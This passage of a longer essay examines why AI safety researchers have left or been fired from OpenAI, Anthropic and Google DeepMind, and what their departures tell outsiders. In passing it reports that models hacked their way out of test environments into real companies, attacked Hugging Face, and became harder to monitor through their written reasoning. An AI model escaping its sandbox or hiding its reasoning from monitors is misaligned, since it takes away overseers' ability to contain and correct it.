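That August, he told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for what would follow. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

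This complaint concerns one of the main benefits of working inside a lab, which is access to the best models. A researcher with that access may discover something alarming and then be unable to tell anyone. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project instead of looking for a more careful lab. There, he and his coauthors wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how AI might escape human control.

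Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, left in May 2024. He had earlier voted to remove Altman, the most forceful measure anyone has attempted from inside a frontier lab. His farewell contained no criticism. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Altman called the parting very sad and Sutskever one of the greatest minds of his generation.

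This exchange is unlikely to be a full account, since the two men had been on opposite sides of a boardroom fight six months earlier, but listing Sutskever among those who resigned in protest would be a guess. His founding of Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024 is more informative. He evidently still wanted to build the technology, but the company planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not distort the work.

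Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and was much blunter. He wrote that he had "been disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" (Fortune, 2024) about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reproduced much of his statement, in which he argued that OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models by working on security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. His team had also failed to get the computing power it needed, despite OpenAI's pledge.

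Leike had complained that OpenAI's leaders were setting the wrong priorities. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised to do it. Later that month, OpenAI responded by announcing a Safety and Security Committee, to be led by Altman. The committee could make recommendations on critical decisions across all the company's projects but could not enforce them.

Before the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic to lead a team working on much the same problems. In his farewell, he told his former colleagues he was counting on them to change OpenAI's culture. So he had stopped believing in his own influence at OpenAI but had not concluded that insiders are powerless. The formula for net risk removed supports a move like his, because the same work does more good at a lab that is more likely to adopt it.

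### Miles Brundage and the freedom to publish

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for about six years, finally as senior adviser for AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness, advising the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. He had earlier led policy research and helped set up OpenAI's program for outside experts to look for dangerous flaws in its models before release. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI.

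According to Fortune (2024), Brundage wrote that he was leaving OpenAI because it had put increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish, and because he expected his warnings to be more effective from a nonprofit. People often dismiss such claims, he wrote, "as hype when they come from industry". He criticized AI companies in general for not giving safety enough attention by default, but avoided attacking OpenAI. He also thanked Altman for comments on a draft of the post.

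Brundage also disagreed with Altman about China. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he favored cooperation on AI safety and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" makes companies and countries more likely to cut corners. It's awkward for an employee to campaign publicly for that view while the chief executive is arguing for competition.

OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to leave, and it disbanded its readiness team and reassigned the members. Brundage went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. He had worked on outside scrutiny of models at OpenAI, and the institute let him continue similar work while criticizing the companies freely.

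Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, had given a similar reason when he left Google in May 2023. Fortune reports that he resigned specifically so that he could speak freely about the risks. Both men could leave for this reason and still think insiders are useful, as long as they thought that their own comparative advantage was in speaking and that an employer made speaking harder. This argument is strongest for people who are already famous or have a policy audience, and weakest for a researcher whose main contribution requires access to unreleased models.

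A company can also end an employee's influence over safety by reassigning them. In 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its team on catastrophic risks, to other work. In the opinion of one former senior employee, who spoke anonymously to Obsolete, Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Mądry stayed at the company, so a count of resignations would miss his case.

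### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic and was the first author of the work on classifiers that block jailbreaks. He had done extremely well by the standards of the "influence from inside" rationale, since Anthropic used the defenses he had helped develop. He had also studied why chatbots flatter people and written one of the first safety cases, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use.

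He resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI and a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organization, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Sharma did not name a decision he objected to, which left Anthropic little to rebut. Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month, but his letter didn't mention that, so the timing is poor evidence of a connection. Unlike the others who left, he planned to return to Britain, explore a degree in poetry and stay out of sight for a while.

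The letter contains no verdict on Anthropic. His remark about pressure supports the argument that competition weakens good intentions, but he applied it to himself as well as the company. He left after succeeding at technical work, which apparently wasn't enough to make him stay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the start of the thread, in which Coxon wrote that he had spent three years "doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic".

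Some news reports got Coxon's career wrong. Fortune's headline for an Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), gave him three years at Anthropic, although the article correctly divides those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for just four months, so he spent most of the three years at OpenAI. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes him as a former safety researcher, but by his own account he worked on pretraining.

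Coxon is a poor example of someone who tried to reform a lab from inside and failed. His work made models more powerful, whereas Sharma and Leike were supposed to reduce the danger directly and so could be disappointed by how little they changed. Coxon's public case also rests on what he saw at the two companies rather than on proposals that managers rejected. If he was right about the danger, his departure took little away from safety work and removed someone who had been speeding the labs up.

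#### The charge against both companies

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. In the passages Nolan quoted, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

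The charge against Anthropic weakens the case for influence from inside more than the charge against OpenAI does. If OpenAI's employees don't take extinction seriously, a worried newcomer might persuade some of them. By Coxon's description, nearly everyone at Anthropic already shares that worry and the company is racing anyway, so adding more worried people can't fix the problem.

Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop this kind of AI. Four months is a short time to judge a company of several thousand people, although he had long experience of its main competitor to compare it with.

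Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic as a company had still not responded the following day, though some of its researchers had backed parts of what he said.

#### The equity he gave up

Coxon left two months before the first portion of his Anthropic equity would have vested in November, the month Anthropic listed its shares. He could have waited to collect it and then published the same thread. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

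The value of what he gave up is not public, but it was probably far below the average employee's stake, since he had only just joined. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still has money in the industry. He accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and went on to propose drastic limits on its main activity, so it seems far-fetched to argue that he stood to gain from his warning on the theory that frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable.

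The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, and people who forfeit nothing may be just as sincere. Axios noted that people who had resigned earlier, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares.

#### The remedies

In September, Coxon appealed mainly to his former colleagues, asking researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". The first quotation closely resembles the opening claim of the inside rationale. Coxon was asking people who believe that claim to stop treating it as settling the question.

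Coxon had a more detailed program by November 9, when he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford. Grayson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that he wanted governments to limit training to 5 percent of AI computing power. The rest could still run existing models for users. Monitors would track what chips were computing, and an international agency would check that everyone kept to the limit. He also called for more alignment research and for companies to release new models in small steps, to give society time to adjust.

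Suppose a lab's chips can do 100 units of work a month and it spends 50 of them on training. The cap would cut this to 5, so a training run that used to take three months would take thirty. But the allowance would grow with the lab's stock of chips. If its total computing power doubled every year, 5 percent of the total would reach the original 50 units after a little more than three years. The cap would give alignment research more time, which is why Coxon wants it, but it would have to become stricter to hold training back for longer.

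Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. This has become harder because in much modern training a model writes huge numbers of answers for a program to score, and models also write answers for customers. A lab could also find training methods that use computing power more efficiently. Coxon suggested creating an agency similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or giving the job to an existing body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, may be a better precedent, because CERN runs experiments and doesn't police anyone.

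At Stanford, Coxon put much more faith in governments than in pressure on individual companies. He told the audience that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they want to appease employees and avoid a mass exodus. If that is true, employees have more power than he seems to allow, because the fear of losing them has already changed what companies say in public. Staff who threatened to leave over a specific, checkable demand might also change what companies do.

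#### What he did next

Coxon told his readers that he was leaving the industry, and he spent at least that autumn speaking publicly full-time. He appeared on ABC's Sunday politics program within five days, and PBS News interviewed him the following week in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council had asked him to testify on October 5, when members were considering a package of AI safeguards.

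Coxon reached a far larger audience than people who had known more. Fortune counted 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post in 2024, roughly 1 million in two days for Sharma's letter, and more than 100 million within days for Coxon's. Leike had run OpenAI's main alignment team, while Coxon was 27 and had never led one. Insiders may therefore not need to wait for the most senior position before warning the public.

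"I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," Coxon said at Stanford. Asked what students should do, he said technically minded ones had about a year to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own development. After that, he said, "it's all politics for all of us". This is odd advice from someone who had just quit one of those labs, but he may have meant it mostly as a forecast of how soon human researchers will stop mattering. If he is right, the inside rationale will no longer apply to anyone whose influence comes from doing research once AI takes over that work.

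### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, they published a letter to the three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes their work, their version of events and what they wanted OpenAI to do next.

All three had worked on safety elsewhere before joining or rejoining OpenAI. Korbak came from Anthropic. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and then led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent organization that tests models for deception and other misbehavior.

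At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The method fails if the reasoning is no longer written in readable words or no longer reflects what the model is doing. Korbak investigated why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor in this way. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and the letter credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the employees' July 2026 statement popularized.

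#### What each of them was accused of

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him in person, never in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

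The letter describes the METR investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI developing its internal policies during the work. The three maintained that Korbak had made every effort to follow the existing rules, and that outside investigators would not have trusted the company without close communication.

Balesni had been trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required him to talk to outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

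Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. By her account, the executive's messages were mixed in with hers, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

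The three also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September article about AI designs that might be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. After the letter appeared, it repeated, in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

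The two sides disagree most directly about the rules, which OpenAI says were clear and the researchers say were still being written. Both could be partly right if the company had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled way to apply it to an outside investigator with unusual access. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing the policy that applied in August and saying which kind of disclosure broke it, without revealing what the researchers disclosed. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation, ordinary enforcement or an overreaction to real mistakes.

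Even if OpenAI's version is correct, the case shows a risk that the usual argument for lab jobs leaves out. Much of what made these three useful was their contact with people outside the company. Safety researchers have little chance of changing how the industry behaves unless they speak to evaluators or rival labs. But speaking to them constantly means handling confidential information every day, and the employer decides afterwards whether the researchers handled it properly.

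The researchers asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to state how staff may work with outside safety groups. In the letter, they did not announce new jobs or tell anyone to resign. They urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is a request to continue using influence from inside.

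#### An earlier dispute about information

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher in similar circumstances before. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until April 2024. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Aschenbrenner said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

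Aschenbrenner said the formal complaint was that he had leaked information by sending a safety document to three outside researchers for comment. He thought he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. After leaving, he published a long series of essays predicting superintelligence within a few years and started an investment fund based on that view.

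This dispute also centers on a document sent to outsiders, with the employee citing a safety concern and the company citing a rule about sharing information. Two disputes at one company aren't enough to show that it uses such rules as a pretext. They do suggest that someone who joins a lab to work with outside experts should get written permission for specific kinds of sharing, rather than rely on what everyone seems to be doing.

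### Reasons and destinations

People who resign rarely have only one reason, so the table gives the one each person emphasized most in public. It omits dismissed researchers because they didn't choose to leave.

| Who resigned | Main reason given | Next step | Position on working inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Influence failed at OpenAI | Started a new lab | Kept the rationale, changed company |
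| Kokotajlo | Influence failed at OpenAI | Forecasting nonprofit | Gave it up for himself |
| Sutskever | Personal project | Started a new AI company | Still building, under different conditions |
| Leike | Influence failed at OpenAI | Anthropic | Kept the rationale, changed employer |
| Brundage | More could be said outside | Policy nonprofit | Gave it up for himself |
| Sharma | Personal, with unease about pressure on values | Planned to study poetry | Left without a general verdict |
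| Coxon | The race overrode good intentions | Public campaigning | Rejected the reasoning he saw at Anthropic |

Whether people left because they had failed to influence their company's leaders or because competition overrode their influence helps to explain where they went. Someone who thinks one company's leaders have the wrong priorities can look for better leaders, as Leike did, or become one, as Amodei did. But moving to a competitor doesn't help someone who thinks competition makes even well-meaning companies reckless. Coxon, who had already worked at the lab with the best reputation for safety, left the industry. Kokotajlo fits this pattern less well, because he blamed OpenAI in particular but did not move to a rival.

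A departing employee's next job may also shape the explanation they give for leaving. A person about to join Anthropic has a reason to describe the problem as OpenAI's, since blaming the whole industry would make the new job hard to defend. Someone who plans to campaign for regulation has a reason to blame the whole industry. Mills would have expected departing employees to choose motives that suited their next audience. People familiar with the work of Leike's team have independently supported his complaint about computing power, while Coxon's claim that the race will force Anthropic to cut corners was still a prediction when he made it.

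Brundage and Kokotajlo both stopped believing that a lab was the best place for them, but a person can conclude that without thinking that others should leave. Brundage's reasons for leaving depended on his being a policy researcher who wanted to publish, and they would have made little sense for Sharma, whose work on classifiers required a company's models and customers. Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, an independent organization, comes closest to combining independence from a lab with continued work on the safety of frontier models.

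When he left, Coxon publicly asked researchers at the labs to reconsider what they were doing, the only person in the table to do so. He asked them to demand different conditions rather than simply quit. Leike wanted his colleagues to reform OpenAI, as did the three researchers it had just fired.

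## What departures show about the people who stay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI. Within about a day, his colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of it, but they kept their jobs. Since they share his fear of AI, that fear can't be the whole reason he left.

Lichtenberg also listed Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but Benton had left the company's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned. Hubinger had managed Benton, and both worked on safety. That makes them a better-matched pair than Hubinger and Coxon, because Coxon trained models and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

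### Agreement about the danger

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade isn't extreme for the field. Nolan points out that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

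They disagreed more about what to do. Coxon's thread raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. They also disagreed about whether a worried person should keep working at a lab. Marks hopes that safety research at Anthropic will make extinction less likely. The Next Web suggests that Coxon and Hubinger had both considered the argument that stopping would hand the lead to someone less worried, but that only Hubinger still found it a good enough reason to stay.

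Benton describes former colleagues as trapped by this argument. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (不懂经, 2026) summarizes *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew about the risks when they joined, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders. Staff said the leaders listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them.

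Coxon's view of the danger seems to have changed too. By the same account, his work at first felt much like other mathematical research, but by the end he was frightened of the models coming next. He may have been more afraid than the colleagues who agreed with him in public.

Coxon and Marks could also both have made the right decision. Coxon's work made models more powerful, so he could reduce the danger a little by stopping. Marks does research meant to reduce the danger, and leaving would mean giving up that research, or at least the company's resources for it. The comparison shows that people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to stay, but it doesn't show whether Marks's research works.

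### What one resignation is worth

Suppose that safety staff have real influence at some labs and hardly any at others, and that 2 in 100 resign in protest each year at the first kind of lab and 4 in 100 at the second. An outsider who thinks a particular lab is equally likely to be either kind watches one safety employee there for a year.

A protest resignation is twice as likely at a lab where influence fails, so if the employee resigns in protest, the outsider should raise the probability of failure from 50 to 67 percent. If the employee stays, the outsider should multiply the odds of failure by 96/98, which lowers the probability only to 49.5 percent. Staying is very weak evidence because nearly everyone stays at both kinds of lab.

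The evidence from many people staying can still add up, though it takes about 34 of them to offset one resignation. If 3 people in a team of 100 resign in protest and 97 stay, the odds of failure rise by only about 8 percent.

A resignation doubles the odds that influence is failing only if the outsider chose that person beforehand. News coverage makes this easy to forget, because journalists report on the people who resign and not on those who stay. If the same rates applied to a company of 5,000 people, about 100 would resign in protest each year where influence works and 200 where it fails. Somebody would resign in either case, so hearing only that somebody had resigned would be no evidence of whether influence works.

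Public resignations over safety are much rarer than that. Either the true rates are far lower, or most people who leave in protest do so quietly.

### Departures that come in groups

Suppose one protest resignation is enough evidence to double the odds that influence from inside is failing at a lab. Three independent resignations would then multiply those odds by eight. But if two of the three people were following the other, a friend, and would have done so whether or not it was failing, the three resignations together only double the odds.

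In February, CNN (2026) described a "wave" of departing AI researchers and executives. Its examples included Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, who thought the world was in peril, and an OpenAI researcher who worried about the technology's potential to manipulate users. The two had different employers and complaints, so counting their departures together gives little evidence of whether safety staff had influence at either company.

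Endorsements can also come in groups. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people who see many others endorse a belief copy them instead of using their own judgment. Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, so he probably wasn't copying Coxon's belief. But he and Marks spoke up that week because Coxon had, so an outsider shouldn't count their posts as two more warnings that arrived independently.

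Even people who don't coordinate may leave for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), described OpenAI's safety researchers as "people sort of individually giving up." If they had all just lost a manager they admired, several might have left whether or not the company was listening to them.

People who leave also differ from those who stay. A very worried researcher with plenty of savings might have a 10 percent chance of resigning in a given year if influence works and a 12 percent chance if it fails. This person's resignation would multiply the odds that influence fails by only 1.2. Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, so his resignation is weak evidence about that group.

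Some people can't easily leave. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* notes that an employee on an H-1B work visa who loses a job in the United States has 60 days to find another sponsor. The paper also raises the concern that the public is reassured when experts keep working at the labs. That reassurance has little basis when an expert's right to live in the country depends on the job.

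### What keeps people quiet

For years, outsiders couldn't learn much from what former OpenAI employees said or didn't say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

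Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements. That July, it said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

A friendly farewell from before then is therefore poor evidence that the person was satisfied. Departing employees couldn't know whether OpenAI would carry out its threat, even if it never did.

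Unvested equity can keep employees at a company after they lose faith in the job. If someone loses faith in March but stays for shares that vest in November, until then they will look just like a colleague who still believes in the job.

Former employees are free to criticize a lab but are still bound by confidentiality rules, and some choose to say little. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. He wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that DeepMind's leaders had made it too hard to publish his research, but he kept the details of his complaints private because he saw no compelling public interest in them. Whatever OpenAI's real reasons for firing three safety researchers in 2026, their former colleagues now have more reason to fear dismissal and to be careful when they talk to outsiders.

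### What California's whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some lab employees who report safety concerns. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

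The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on their response. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have qualified, although older California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking to the authorities.

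SB 53 protects safety staff who report a problem to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix it. It doesn't protect reports to journalists, the public or independent evaluators such as METR. The attorney general may therefore learn things that the public never hears, and outsiders still can't assume that safety staff would speak publicly if something were wrong.

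### How many safety staff leave

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Most of that decline happened within several months.

The estimate comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who made it four months after he left, and it depends on whom he counted as safety staff. Some who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Those who left included OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic and said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others who left shared his concerns but couldn't speak for all of them.

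For comparison, TechDefused reports that Anthropic keeps 80 percent of its staff for two years, the best rate among frontier labs. If people leave at a steady rate, that means about 11 percent leave each year, or about three people in a group of 30. Losing 14 therefore looks like much more than ordinary turnover, even if Kokotajlo was wrong about several of them.

The 80 percent retention figure is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's safety staff have influence. It covers other employees too, and it counts a safety researcher who gives up and joins a product team as retained. It also doesn't separate people who left in protest from those who retired or found better pay.

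No frontier lab appears to publish the numbers that would help outsiders most: how many safety researchers it had at the start of the year, how many joined, left or changed teams, and where the departing researchers went.

### When the most worried people go

Departures can make a team less willing to object even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose 12 of a lab's 30 safety researchers would sign an objection to a dangerous release, and 10 of those 12 resign. Only 2 of the remaining 20 would sign, so the share willing to object falls from 40 to 10 percent. A manager might conclude that the team had become more comfortable with the company's plans. New recruits would see almost nobody object and might decide that objecting isn't normal there.

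Kokotajlo thought something like this was happening at OpenAI. He told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginal, and that the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable. He wasn't surprised that AI companies concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race. One departure can also lead to another. Kokotajlo had been thinking of leaving before the boardroom fight of November 2023, and said that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal".

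Coxon's resignation had the opposite effect, at least at first. Hubinger and Marks spoke more openly after it, and paddo reports that two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said the labs should slow down. Benton's move to METR may also help his former colleagues, since an evaluator who knows how a lab works can ask it better questions. The departure of a worried colleague does the most damage when that person stops speaking up.

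### Saying in advance what would make you leave

A person's decision to stay is much better evidence if they have already said what would make them leave. In the earlier example, an ordinary employee has a 4 percent chance of resigning each year where influence fails. Suppose another employee publishes a condition for leaving, and outsiders trust this person enough to put the chance at 50 percent where influence fails and still 2 percent where it works.

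If this employee stays, the outsider should multiply the odds of failure by 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, which nearly halves them. That is as much evidence as 33 ordinary employees staying would provide. This holds only if the employee will keep to the condition and can tell when the lab has met it.

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he said that being unable to do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He would also leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, though he thought he was more likely to find better work elsewhere.

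Outsiders can see what Carlsmith publishes, so they can partly check the condition about writing, but they can't check the others, which depend on his judgment. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. He wishes he were more confident that it would, but he didn't promise to resign if it failed to.

Carlini relied more on being able to change his mind. He chose Anthropic over starting a nonprofit or joining a university partly because he could leave after two months if everything was terrible and, in his words, "no one but me is worse off for it". With a nonprofit, he would have had to stay two or three years to avoid wasting its donors' money.

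This is a sensible reason to try a job, but leaving gets harder as equity accumulates and colleagues become friends. Carlini partly dealt with this by committing to only one year. He also doubted that full AGI would arrive within two or three years, and wrote that if it looked possible after a year, he should probably rethink his decision completely. In July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", signed by lab employees, said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. That would be a good time for him to rethink, though he might still decide to stay.

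In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky discussed when a company should pause rather than when an employee should quit. Listeners had asked which AI abilities should make Anthropic halt development. Speaking only for himself, he declined to name any. He saw no good reason to pause, however capable an AI was, if the company had a strong enough case that the AI wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm.

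At the other extreme, if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say, "I don't want to be a part of this." In uncertain cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or whether rivals might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on.

Karnofsky had been more enthusiastic about fixed conditions in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that companies and governments could agree on what protections a dangerous ability would require without agreeing on how soon it would arrive. The two positions are compatible, because a company can add protections without stopping, but the later one gives outsiders much less to check.

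Karnofsky is right that a model's abilities don't determine how dangerous it is. But his approach makes the decision depend on a political forecast, made under pressure by people who may lose a fortune if they stop. Employees could dispute even "concrete signs". Marks wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. One employee might see that as evidence of bad intentions and another as evidence of recklessness, so Karnofsky's rule might lead them to opposite decisions.

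Coxon's resignation thread also suggested a possible condition for quitting. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking researchers whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL, or reinforcement learning, is a way of training models by rewarding them. An employee could decide to quit before such a run, but would need to define "superintelligent" and "rigorous" in advance.

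### Whether people keep to their conditions

Research on escalating commitment suggests that people find it hard to abandon a choice they are responsible for. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive funding research at two divisions. Some chose which division to back, and others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the division had performed and gave them another $20 million to divide.

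Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million. Those whose choice had gone well gave it about $9 million, as did those who had inherited someone else's bad choice. The money was imaginary. It can also make sense to spend more on a struggling division, just as a dangerous lab may need more safety researchers, but that doesn't explain why students spent more when the bad choice was their own.

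A lab employee who has publicly defended taking the job is in a similar position to the students who made the first choice. Carlsmith seems to have anticipated this, and wrote that if he was wrong he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up". Kokotajlo left OpenAI, but told Goldman that he regretted not leaving sooner.

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into a failing course of action if they had set a minimum result beforehand and planned to change course if they missed it. This suggests that it may help researchers to choose an exit condition before starting the job, when they have fewer past decisions to defend.

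But people can also disagree about whether a promise has been broken. In 2018, Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026, Google made a deal to supply AI to the military. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as turntrout, resigned because the deal lacked restrictions against such weapons.

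Turner had spent months trying to stop it and had organized a petition to Dean that more than 250 colleagues signed. Turner thought the honest options for those who had made the pledge were now to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. They could answer that the pledge never mentioned resigning and that selling general-purpose AI isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons. A condition naming the contract terms they would refuse would have left less room for argument.

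Dean was leaving Google by August, but his departure is poor evidence that he was keeping the pledge. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean wanted more freedom to work on scientific discoveries, including when that wasn't in a company's financial interest.

An Anthropic capabilities researcher doubted that published conditions would mean much. When the blogger lovkush suggested them at a party, the researcher predicted that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. (lovkush admits to a shaky memory of the conversation.) lovkush then proposed that employees reconsider their jobs every six months and announce whether they were staying. People could copy that statement too, but lovkush thought most wouldn't claim to have reflected if they hadn't.

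*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes that employees pledge to stop capabilities work for some months if enough people at every frontier lab make the same pledge. Organizers would keep the names secret until the threshold was met but publish running totals. Those totals would help distinguish people who stay because quitting alone seems useless from people who would stay anyway. The proposal still lacks a risk-free way to confirm where someone works without the employer finding out.
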